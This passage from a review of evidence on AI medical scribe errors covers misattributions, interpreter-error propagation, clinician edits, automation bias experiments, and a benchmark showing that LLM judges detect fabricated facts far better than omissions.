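The census gives a better idea than most earlier tests of how common misattributions are, because it included separate searches for several forms of them. The searches produced 28 verified findings about the wrong person or source, 39 about timing, 18 in which a patient's account appeared as an examination, and 25 in which a plan or possibility appeared as done or definite. These total 110, compared with 97 from the search for fabricated content and 78 from the search for omissions. The comparison is rough, since the timing errors include invented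 dates and some findings are repeats. Excluding the timing errors leaves 71, so misattributions still don't look rare in these notes.

Fox and colleagues also used a model to grade severity, which rated 476 of 617 findings critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or endanger the patient. The earlier steps had already removed most of the trivial errors, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of scribe errors are critical.

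### Examinations that never took place

Two of the three scribes in the census wrote examination findings into notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still included a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

When a scribe wrongly records a finding as the doctor's observation, the error is usually a misattribution of source, because the finding came from the patient's description of the symptoms. If nobody described the finding, the entry is a fabrication. A reviewer who checks only whether the content appears in the transcript may miss a misattribution, since the patient's description is there.

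The next doctor will probably give an observed finding more weight than a patient's description over the phone, and may see less need to look at a rash if the note records that a colleague already did. The model that graded severity rated all 42 findings in this group as critical.

Fox and colleagues found these errors in ten consultations but give no rate, because they didn't know how many of the other consultations were by phone. Similar errors occurred elsewhere in the census. One scribe recorded a patient's home temperature reading as a measured vital sign and changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C, an error that is easy to notice because the value is impossible. Another note recorded a heart tracing as performed when the clinic still had to arrange it, which could lead a later reader to assume that someone had checked the result.

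### How the review standard changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues also tested their own method, and the results affect how to read every other test in this section. They had the same model review 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, again with the same evidence, changing only the instruction. Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject an error if it was uncertain or could defend the note at all. Under the lenient one, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

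| Reviewing model and instruction | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with at least one error | Omissions as a share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The same notes could thus be reported as containing errors about a quarter of the time or nearly all of the time, and neither figure is the true rate. The two clinicians who checked the census also saw 13 proposed errors that the strict reviewers had rejected, and judged all of them genuine. This suggests that doctors set a lower bar for what counts as an error, but these two accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with anything already flagged.

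The definition of a hallucination can have a similar effect. Vachhani and colleagues (2026), whose work Fox and colleagues cite, cut the share of notes flagged for hallucinations from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported. If a doctor prescribes an inhaler and the note adds "asthma", reviewers may disagree about whether the diagnosis was fabricated or reasonably inferred.

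Reviewers judging omissions also have to decide where in the note a fact must appear. In a sample of 40 omissions that the strict reviewers had rejected, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A test may count an allergy as present even if it appears only in the middle of the history, but a doctor who looks only at the allergy list will miss it.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in the census. The share was 54% and 83% for the two products Biro and colleagues tested, 76.3% in a test of five scribes by Anderson and colleagues (2025), and 86.3% for ChatGPT-4. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone could produce a spread about this large, so the figures don't necessarily reflect differences between the scribes.

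Their experiment supports this only in part. The lenient instruction increased the number of accepted errors more than eightfold, but it raised the share of omissions among them by only about six percentage points. Even if a reviewer had accepted every proposed error in the sample, omissions would have made up only 31.1% of them.

How reviewers search probably matters more than how strictly they judge. Only one of the 11 targeted searches in the census looked for missing facts, whereas Kernberg and colleagues' raters started from a list of facts the note should contain. Strict review then further reduced omissions' share of the errors, because it accepted only 6.1% of the proposed omissions, compared with 24.6% of the proposed fabrications. A model can check whether a stated fact appears in the transcript, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note requires judgement.

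Products also differ. Biro and colleagues tested two products with the same method and found a gap of 29 percentage points between them. If the figure is 23% in one test and 86% in another, readers therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the scribes.

The census found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% of notes in which physicians reported one in Taylor and colleagues' Californian pilot. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because strict AI reviewers produced the first figure and doctors judging drafts of their own visits produced the second.

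### What a scribe can't see

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* measured how much information a scribe misses because nobody says it aloud. Ten pharmacists wore camera glasses while they acted out interviews about patients' medicines, with the packages visible. Google's Gemini model then drafted two medication histories for each of 100 interviews, one from video with sound and one from sound alone.

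| | Video with sound | Sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entries correct | 2,114 of 2,160 (98%) | 1,750 of 2,160 (81%) |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| Commission errors | 36 | 52 |

Adding video removed nearly all of the omissions. The largest improvement was in the strength and form of each drug, which the model recorded correctly 97% of the time with video and 28% without it. Pharmacists seldom need to read aloud what is printed on a box in front of them, so comparing the notes with a transcript, as most teams do, would have missed many of these omissions.

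Commission errors fell much less, and that difference could be due to chance. With video, the model still recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg and replaced one drug in a combined prostate medicine with another. Omissions made up 87% of the errors with sound alone but 22% with video, although the interviews and the model were the same. The researchers had refined their instructions using video, so better instructions might have improved the results from sound alone.

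### Errors that begin with an interpreter

When a doctor and patient speak through an interpreter, the scribe picks up two versions of much of the conversation, which may differ. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations in English and Spanish in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out the scripts, and the researchers played the recordings to two scribes. One scribe's notes contained 11 of the 20 errors, and the other's contained 12.

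| Interpreter's error | First scribe | Second scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Replaced something | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Added something | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Errors in the patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Errors in the doctor's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The scribes nearly always repeated the interpreter's errors in translating what the patient said, but mostly avoided errors in the translation of what the doctor said. This may be because they handle English better than Spanish or give the doctor's words more weight, though neither explanation covers every case. The first scribe twice recovered facts that the interpreter had dropped, including a child's wheezing, which it could only have taken from the Spanish.

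Some of the interpreter's omissions led to false statements in the notes. One patient said that he didn't hear well and sometimes had ringing in his right ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and the first scribe wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". In another scenario, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no. Both scribes recorded that he had neither, although he hadn't been asked about black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach.

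Rabotin and colleagues counted these false denials as interpreter errors that had spread. Counting them as new scribe errors would have changed the totals from 11 and 12 to 9 and 11. With only 20 planted errors, the differences between types are at best suggestive.

An accurate record of a doctor's advice can also hide an interpreter's dangerous mistake. A doctor advised two extra-strength Tylenol (paracetamol) tablets every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes recorded six hours, so the researchers counted this as an error that hadn't spread to the notes. But a patient following the interpreter's instruction could take 6 grams a day, above the usual limit of 4. A doctor who later read the note would have no reason to suspect the mistake.

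### Comparisons with notes written by people

Counting an AI scribe's errors doesn't show whether its notes are worse than the human notes they replace. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard primary care cases. Thirty raters, who didn't know who or what had written each note, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality.

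Foo, Tan and Stevens came to nearly the opposite conclusion in Australia, that AI notes could be as good as human notes or better, particularly for accuracy, thoroughness and brevity. Their paper, *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human* (2026), compared four commercial scribes with doctors in simulated general practice consultations. It reported hallucinations in both the AI and the human notes.

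The products and cases differed, but the scoring may also help explain the gap between the two teams' results. Both used versions of the PDQI-9, a scale for rating notes on qualities such as accuracy and organisation. In an earlier study, two people scored each of 220 emergency department notes, and their scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean perfect agreement).

A note can also score well overall and still contain errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes of six primary care scribes as good or excellent, although all six scribes left something out. Draper and colleagues found that a note's overall quality score was only weakly related to the clinical seriousness of its errors.

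In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians wrote notes from the same kind of transcripts that GPT-4 had used, and other doctors checked them in the same way. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. If that held more widely, replacing human notes with AI drafts would shift the mix of errors towards missing facts. However, this was a single experiment by a vendor, and the clinicians were summarising transcripts rather than writing about patients they had just seen.

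### Ratings of the effect on decisions

Few tests measure whether a draft would change a doctor's decisions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting*, before Severance Hospital in Seoul began using AI to draft pre-anaesthetic assessments. The software drafted these from existing charts, so it was more like a chart summariser than a scribe. Two physicians each read 100 drafts and judged how they would influence medical decisions.

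Of the 200 ratings, 69 (34.5%) were positive, 98 (49%) indicated no effect and 33 (16.5%) were negative. Two physicians rated each of the 100 drafts, so between 17 and 33 drafts received at least one negative rating, depending on how often the physicians agreed. The physicians were predicting how the drafts would influence judgement. No anaesthetic was given on the basis of the drafts, so the ratings don't show how often they would impair actual decisions.

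The result may not apply to other software or even to other types of document. Kim and colleagues used a small model that could run inside the hospital. Its emergency department summaries scored 4.73 out of 5 for the correctness of their medical information, compared with 3.88 for its anaesthetic assessments. They didn't report which errors led to the negative ratings, so the drafts that worried the physicians could have contained false statements, lacked important facts, or both.

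## Reports from clinics that use AI scribes

Unlike staged consultations, live clinics involve real patients and doctors who need the notes for their own work. But most reports from live clinics describe only the errors that clinicians noticed.

### What doctors found in their own drafts

In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but most rated fewer, and the physicians rated 356 in total.

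For each draft, the physician recorded whether it contained an omission, a hallucination, an accidental inclusion or bias. Bias meant wording or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group. Most misattributions would count as accidental inclusions. The physician then rated how much harm the error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

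| Severity rating | Omissions | Hallucinations | Accidental inclusions | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 64 | 41 | 33 | 4 |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 7 (10.9%) | 9 (22.0%) | 5 (15.2%) | 2 (50%) |

A hallucination was twice as likely as an omission to be rated 4 or 5, although with so few serious errors the difference could be due to chance. Hallucinations and accidental inclusions together accounted for 14 of the serious errors, and omissions for 7. But in the controlled tests by Draper and colleagues and by Asgari and colleagues, most of the serious errors were omissions.

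The pilot's counting method may be part of the reason. Physicians recorded each kind of error at most once per draft, so a draft that left out five facts added only one omission to the total. The totals also seem to exclude errors that physicians rated 0, because the published table labels that row "no concerns".

Taylor and colleagues give examples for each rating, including these:

| Rating | Wrong content | Missing content |
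|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave | No example |
| 1 | A referral still to be made, when the patient already had a spine clinic appointment | The patient's use of supplements |
| 2 | A spouse's anxiety drug listed as the patient's | No example |
| 3 | A false statement that the patient was on methadone | Advice about home safety and assisted living |
| 4 | A false statement that the patient had diabetes | The patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a medication change |
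| 5 | A false instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug | A CT scan that the doctor had discussed |

In these examples, false statements about drugs got scores from 2 to 5, so an error's severity is hard to judge from its kind alone. The error about the spouse's anxiety drug got only a 2, but Cornish and colleagues' physicians in Toronto rated a similar mix-up over a husband's painkiller as severe. The Toronto hospital had already ordered the painkiller, whereas a drug listed in a clinic note has no effect until someone acts on it. Only one physician rated each draft at Davis, and another might have given the anxiety drug error a higher score.

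The scale also combines risk to patients with risk to doctors and health systems. A 0 means negligible risk to "the patient, physician, or health system", so some ratings may partly reflect legal worries. A doctor might give the missing CT scan a 5 because the next clinician won't know to follow it up, or because the omission would weaken the doctor's defense in a lawsuit.

### Which errors the ratings miss

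The physicians had no recording and rated their drafts from memory. Half of the ratings came within four hours of the visit, but a quarter came more than 21 hours after it. As their memory faded, physicians probably missed more omissions than false statements, because the false statements were still on the screen. This could be another reason why the pilot found so few serious omissions.

The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe early. Enthusiasts may be more forgiving of errors than other doctors, or may check more carefully because they know they are in a pilot. Surveys of current users leave out doctors who tried a scribe and gave it up. According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), some physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, tried a scribe, caught errors and decided they couldn't trust it.

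The ratings also cover only errors that a doctor had found and could still correct. They exclude errors the doctor overlooked, which are the most likely to reach patients.

### What users complain about

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that physicians at a large American hospital system typed into their scribe's app between June 2024 and October 2025. Of 50,123 visits, 467 had a comment. Software grouped the comments by topic, and the researchers set aside 77 that didn't concern safety.

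Medications were the most common topic, with 72 of the remaining 390 comments (18.5%). Physicians complained of misspelled drug names, wrong doses and missing instructions for raising or tapering a dose. Another 59 comments (15.1%) were mainly about conversations that the draft left out or summarised badly, such as a discussion of the risks and benefits of surgery. Misattribution and mistaken identity were the subject of 37 comments (9.5%), some of them about drafts that confused a patient's history with a carer's. Some of the 390 comments, such as complaints about formatting, had little to do with safety.

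A few physicians wrote most of the comments. Only 55 of the 470 physicians wrote any, and one wrote 151. The second-largest topic was sleep medicine, apparently because of a single sleep specialist. When the researchers kept no more than ten comments from each physician, 21 of the remaining 101 were still about medications, but misattribution no longer formed a separate topic.

Fewer than 1% of the drafts would have had a safety problem if every draft without a comment had been correct. At Davis, where the team asked physicians to look for errors, 32% of the drafts had at least one. The scribes may have differed, but much of the gap is probably due to under-reporting. Dai and colleagues point out that a physician may correct an error without telling anyone.

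The general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care* reported errors far more often. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. About half (52%) called the errors insignificant or minor, and 14% called them significant to critical. These are percentages of doctors, not of errors. The doctors estimated from memory, and 86% of them used the same product, Heidi Health.

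The survey lists the circumstances in which errors were most common but doesn't break the errors down by kind. Doctors most often named consultations with several patients or carers in the room (38%), followed by complex medical histories (35%) and patients whose main language wasn't English (31%). The first result fits the complaints about misattribution, since a scribe has more chances to attribute a fact to the wrong person when several people are talking. One doctor wrote that the scribe could "miss important bits".

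*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes another drug-name error at the Amsterdam cardiology clinic where pantoprazole became "plant care". The scribe turned nebivolol, a heart and blood pressure drug, into "patient rapporteert geen lol", Dutch for "patient reports no fun". A reader would probably spot such an odd sentence. But deleting it still leaves nebivolol out of the draft, and the doctor has to work out what the patient actually said. An error that produces the name of another real drug, as in one of the complaints to Healthwatch England, is more dangerous because the sentence still makes sense.

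The cardiologists usually skim junior doctors' notes before signing them. They found it unsafe to skim AI drafts and now advise reading every line.

### What clinicians change before signing

Edits can reveal errors that nobody reports, but the amount of editing is a poor measure of the number of errors. At Davis, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their drafts, about four times as many as family doctors, but reported no errors above 0 in the 26 drafts they rated. They may have been rewriting for style or adding detail. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that editing varied more between individual clinicians than between specialties, and that a small group edited very little.

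In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine, and identified 713 edited passages. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%; some passages fell into more than one category. In one example, a clinician replaced "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra with 500 mg. In another, after a negative blood test, a clinician changed a definite diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease, to a suspected drug rash.

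The researchers didn't check which version was correct, and the sample included only edited notes. The percentages therefore show where clinicians make changes, not how often scribes make mistakes.

In Guo and colleagues' interviews with 30 clinicians at Irvine, 25 described editing notes to make them more precise or complete, and 17 described correcting inaccuracies. Some of the inaccuracies were misattributions, such as linking a real treatment to the wrong reason. One specialist prescribes certain drugs for an overactive bladder, but the draft made them look like an inappropriate treatment for recurrent urinary infections. Another clinician found that the draft recorded a suspected diagnosis as confirmed unless the doctor said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it.

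*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared the transcript, the AI draft and the final note for 248 visits to a Melbourne emergency department in mid-2025. Doctors added 18,140 words to the drafts and deleted 2,274. A language model checked whether each addition was in the transcript.

| Part of the note | Additions | Already in the transcript | Deletions |
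|---|---|---|---|
| History of the current problem | 195 | 158 (81%) | 71 |
| Management plan | 193 | 148 (77%) | 69 |
| Impression (the likely diagnosis) | 154 | 147 (95%) | 37 |
| Social history | 113 | 90 (80%) | 30 |
| Past medical history | 112 | 93 (83%) | 35 |
| Medications | 105 | 86 (82%) | 29 |
| Total | 872 | 722 (83%) | 271 |

On average, doctors made about three additions per note that repeated something from the transcript. Many of these additions probably restored details the scribe had omitted, though some may have reworded a sentence the doctor had deleted. Doctors made few deletions, which could mean that the drafts contained little false content or that doctors overlooked it. The paper lists NexusMD.ai, which supplied the scribe, as an affiliation.

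An American analysis, *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), found almost the opposite. Researchers had a language model draft notes from recordings of 3,000 primary care visits, then compared the drafts with notes based on the patients' records. Only 14.9% of the facts missing from the drafts were in the transcript. A clinician could have supplied 47% of the missing facts by answering a short question, for example about something the doctor saw, something the conversation only implied, or a word that the speech recognition had garbled.

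The two studies used different standards. The Melbourne doctors could dictate their examination findings to the scribe, so more of those findings appeared in the transcript. The American reference notes may have included facts from the chart that nobody mentioned at the visit. A check against the transcript would have found most of the missing facts in Melbourne but only about one in seven in the American sample.

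### Errors that remain in signed notes

Doctors at Davis left 14.9% of drafts unedited. If these contained serious errors as often as the rated drafts did (5.3%), about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 of the 7,545, would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The real number may be lower, since a good draft needs less editing. But edited notes can keep errors too, and Taylor and colleagues didn't report whether physicians corrected the 19 drafts in which they had found serious errors.

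Some doctors may sign drafts without reading them. Medical Economics reports that about 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, use a scribe, and that the system has no technical way to confirm that they read a note before signing it.

Patients' complaints are direct evidence that errors reach medical records. The watchdog Healthwatch England began the research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after patients told its local branches that scribes were causing errors in their records. Stanciuc counts 27 scribes in use in the English health service. Nobody knows how many of their notes contain such errors, because the complaints come only from patients who read their records and noticed something wrong.

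Signed notes contained errors before AI scribes too, so the extra risk depends on what the scribe replaces. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored a clinician's note and an AI note for each of 18 real appointments. The AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 vs 4.83 out of 5) but higher for thoroughness (4.56 vs 3.94). On these scores, switching to AI notes would reduce omissions but slightly increase false content. Asgari and colleagues found the reverse when clinicians summarised transcripts, and 18 appointments are too few to settle the question.

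Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a randomised trial in which Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with doctors' usual methods. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout but produced clinically significant inaccuracies. The scribe groups covered 48,349 visits, but Fox and colleagues note that the trial relied on a survey to identify errors and didn't audit the notes. Random assignment would have allowed a fair comparison of wrong prescriptions or missed diagnoses between the groups, but a survey of physicians can't provide one.

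A study of 8,581 clinicians at five American health systems measured documentation time and the number of visits, according to Medical Economics. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026), a before-and-after study at several hospital sites, assessed documentation time, note quality and the experience of clinicians and patients.

No published study appears to have compared a large sample of signed notes from live clinics with recordings and counted the remaining errors. None appears to have linked the use of scribes to injuries either. In August 2026, Sorin and Klang were still calling for research that follows errors after notes are signed. In September 2026, a University of Edinburgh review found only 13 empirical studies on how clinics introduce scribes, and it drew its account of the risks largely from editorials and opinion pieces.

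Akhlaghi and colleagues had the three documents needed to audit signed notes, but they used them to measure editing and estimate the time saved. Elsewhere, the recording may be deleted before anyone checks it. The Amsterdam hospital, for example, deletes its audio after a week.

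## Experiments on whether people and software catch each kind of error

Without a large audit of signed notes, experiments are the best available way to estimate the miss rate. An error that reviewers reliably remove does little harm, however dangerous it would have been in the record. If reviewers were twice as likely to miss an omission as a false statement, each omission in a draft would count twice as much in the formula for expected harm.

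### Recall and recognition

*For the record* makes the common argument that omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because a reviewer can recognise a false statement on the screen but has to recall a missing fact. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces, may make the problem worse.

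This is plausible, but false statements don't always look false. Four of the seven scribes in Draper and colleagues' test added a diagnosis that the doctor hadn't made but easily could have. A doctor can also miss a misattributed drug because they remember hearing its name. Some omissions, meanwhile, are easy to see. An empty space under "Allergies" prompts a doctor to think about allergies, and a reviewer who has the transcript can compare it with the note instead of relying on memory.

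### Experiments with clinicians

Few experiments address whether people or software catch each kind of error, and most involved only a handful of reviewers or errors. In the most direct one, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, rather than in notes. They did this in 2025, in a study separate from their test of two scribes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the objective errors, with no clear difference between the two. The physicians didn't have the source document, however, and a reply to a patient probably draws less on a doctor's memory of a conversation than a visit note does.

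*CARE* includes a small study in which three clinicians checked AI summaries of visits and hospital stays with the source text beside them. In the 38 reviews they did without software help, they highlighted 50.4% of the important facts missing from the summaries and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences.

These two rates are also close, but they measure slightly different things. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, which would have changed unsupported sentences whether or not the clinician noticed anything wrong with them. The clinicians also highlighted about 33 source sentences per review. Only 15% of these were omissions according to GPT-5, which supplied the answer key, so some of the correct highlights may have been luck.

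The share of errors highlighted varied far more between clinicians than between the two kinds of error. One clinician highlighted 70% of the omissions, another 63% and the third 20%. All three are co-authors of the paper, and their reviews took over 11 minutes on average. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a scribe's draft.

In another 37 reviews, software highlighted likely omissions. The clinicians and the software together found 79.0% of the omissions, but the clinicians don't seem to have corrected more of them than they did without the software. GPT-5 checked the edited summaries and found that editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without the software. A clinician can notice that a fact is missing and decide that the summary doesn't need it.

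*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one fabrication and six omissions. The fabrication recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false entry. The researchers compared the omissions with 36 notes that physicians had written on the same cases without AI, and 21 of those notes left out the same item. They concluded that the missing items probably weren't critical to safety. If so, a reviewer who didn't restore them may have made a reasonable choice, so it is hard to define a miss rate for omissions.

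Reviewers seem to do better when finding errors is their whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. These totals combine all error types, so they don't show whether omissions were harder to find. In another test that Fox and colleagues cite, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. A missing word may be easier to notice than a missing allergy, because it can make a sentence read oddly, while a note that omits an allergy still reads normally.

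Guo and colleagues found that clinicians in live clinics often correct visible details such as names, doses and the specifics of tests. But the emergency doctors in Melbourne added far more text than they deleted, so doctors also restore missing facts. Nobody counted the errors that remained in either study, so the miss rates are unknown. Doctors also vary in how many notes they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of the general practitioners who used a scribe said they corrected nearly all of their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

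None of these experiments gives a separate miss rate for misattributions. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues about a spouse's transplant that appeared in a patient's draft, but they could only describe the mistakes they had caught.

In the two experiments that measured both omissions and false statements in AI-drafted text, reviewers missed between half and three-quarters of each. This is weak evidence against omissions being much harder to catch, and either kind could still be harder to catch than the other. If the miss rates are equal, they cancel out when the two kinds are compared, and which kind does more harm depends on the other factors in the formula.

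### Wrong advice and missing advice

Two related experiments show how clinicians respond when a computer gives them false information or leaves something out. They tested AI advice rather than records, so they don't measure how often clinicians miss errors in notes.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 40 mammograms looked, and an AI suggested a deliberately wrong rating for 12 of them. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

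The mammogram gave the radiologists the evidence they needed to reject the suggestion, so recognising a false statement is evidently not always easy. But a mammogram is more open to interpretation than a statement like "takes warfarin", and doctors may resist a false statement about their own patient better than these figures indicate.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) compared wrong advice with missing advice. They gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause it, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment.

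Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with an AI tool that estimated how likely each disease was. The researchers randomly chose 125 clinicians to see all the predictions. For the other 134, the tool withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that left the decision to the clinician. The table covers only decisions for which the tool's prediction was wrong or was one of the few correct ones withheld from the second group.

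| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions led to more overtreatment and more undertreatment. Withheld predictions led only to more undertreatment, even though the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate that the disease was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have assumed it was absent anyway, or that the predictions on the screen may have drawn their attention away from the disease whose prediction was withheld.

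This resembles the pattern in studies of real records, where omissions mostly stop or delay care and false entries both trigger and block it. But a diagnosis missing from a note could have a larger effect, because the tool in the trial indicated that it was withholding something, while an omission in a note comes without warning. Prior experience with decision-support software may help. The rate of undertreatment rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such software, compared with 13 among the others, though the researchers didn't test whether chance could explain the difference.

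### A benchmark for LLM judges

Scribes produce too many notes for clinicians to audit them all, so vendors also use LLM judges, language models that check another model's note against the transcript. Fox and colleagues built a benchmark in August 2026 to test whether these judges notice omissions. The judges they tested included one run by their own company, Composo.

The benchmark required notes that were each missing exactly one known fact. Public collections of mock consultations include notes by clinicians, but these were too incomplete to use. Models compared 98 of the notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in each, averaging about 11 per note in the British collection and 7 in the American one.

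Fox and colleagues therefore made their own clean notes. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, other models checked the list, and the team used the list to repair the note. They then found every place where the note stated a given fact and deleted the fact from some or all of those places.

Deleting a fact was hard because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Models from two different companies checked 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and 71 passed. In most of the failures, the fact was still in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

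The test set has 293 notes that omit a fact. In 150, no trace of the fact remains, in 86 a fragment survives, and in 57 the note still states the fact somewhere else. Another 202 notes contain one added or altered fact, and 112 are clean.

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge, one for each combination of three choices. They told the judge to check accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, asked for a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of ten, and asked once or eight times. Their main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.5.

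| Judge's task | Added or altered facts (paired) | Omissions (paired) | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, asked once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

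Across all eight versions, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Judges that also looked for missing facts did little better on omissions than those that checked only accuracy. The best of the eight reached 0.68 on omitted critical facts and 0.69 on facts missing from the note entirely, but it did hardly better than chance when the note still stated the omitted fact elsewhere.

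Paired discrimination also overstates how well the judges would do in practice, because nobody checking a real note has an error-free copy to compare it with. On single notes, no version flagged omissions reliably without also flagging a large share of clean notes.

A Gemini model used as the judge also did worse on omissions (0.68) than on added or altered facts (0.96). It was more useful on single notes, however, flagging about 20% of those with an omission and 2% of the clean ones. The eight main versions ran with the model's reasoning switched off, as a cheap production system might. With reasoning turned up, one version's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 in a smaller test, but its score on added and altered facts rose too, so the gap didn't close. Stronger models may do better than any of these.

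### Why rewording and voting failed

Composo's own judge came with an instruction that omissions are not errors. With that instruction, it flagged 16.4% of the notes with an omission. This fell to 13.1% when Fox and colleagues deleted the instruction, and rose to 25.6% when they told the judge to report important omissions. But the judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes under all three wordings, more than the 10% that Fox and colleagues consider workable.

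Asking a judge eight times and combining its answers raised paired discrimination on omissions by an average of only 0.04. An automated optimiser also repeatedly rewrote prompts and kept the versions that scored better. Its best rewrite of the strongest judge's prompt gained 0.004 on new consultations, far less than the normal variation between runs.

Fox and colleagues think these remedies failed because an omission leaves no text to check. A model that reads "takes warfarin" can look for warfarin in the transcript, but a model asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for. An earlier test outside medicine, AbsenceBench, found the same weakness even when models had both the original document and the edited one. Models did much better when researchers put a marker wherever they had removed text. This can't be done with real notes, because placing a marker requires already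 knowing where the omission is.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the open question with many narrow ones. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 on average.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
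3. A judge takes each fact and decides whether the note records it fully, partly or not at all.
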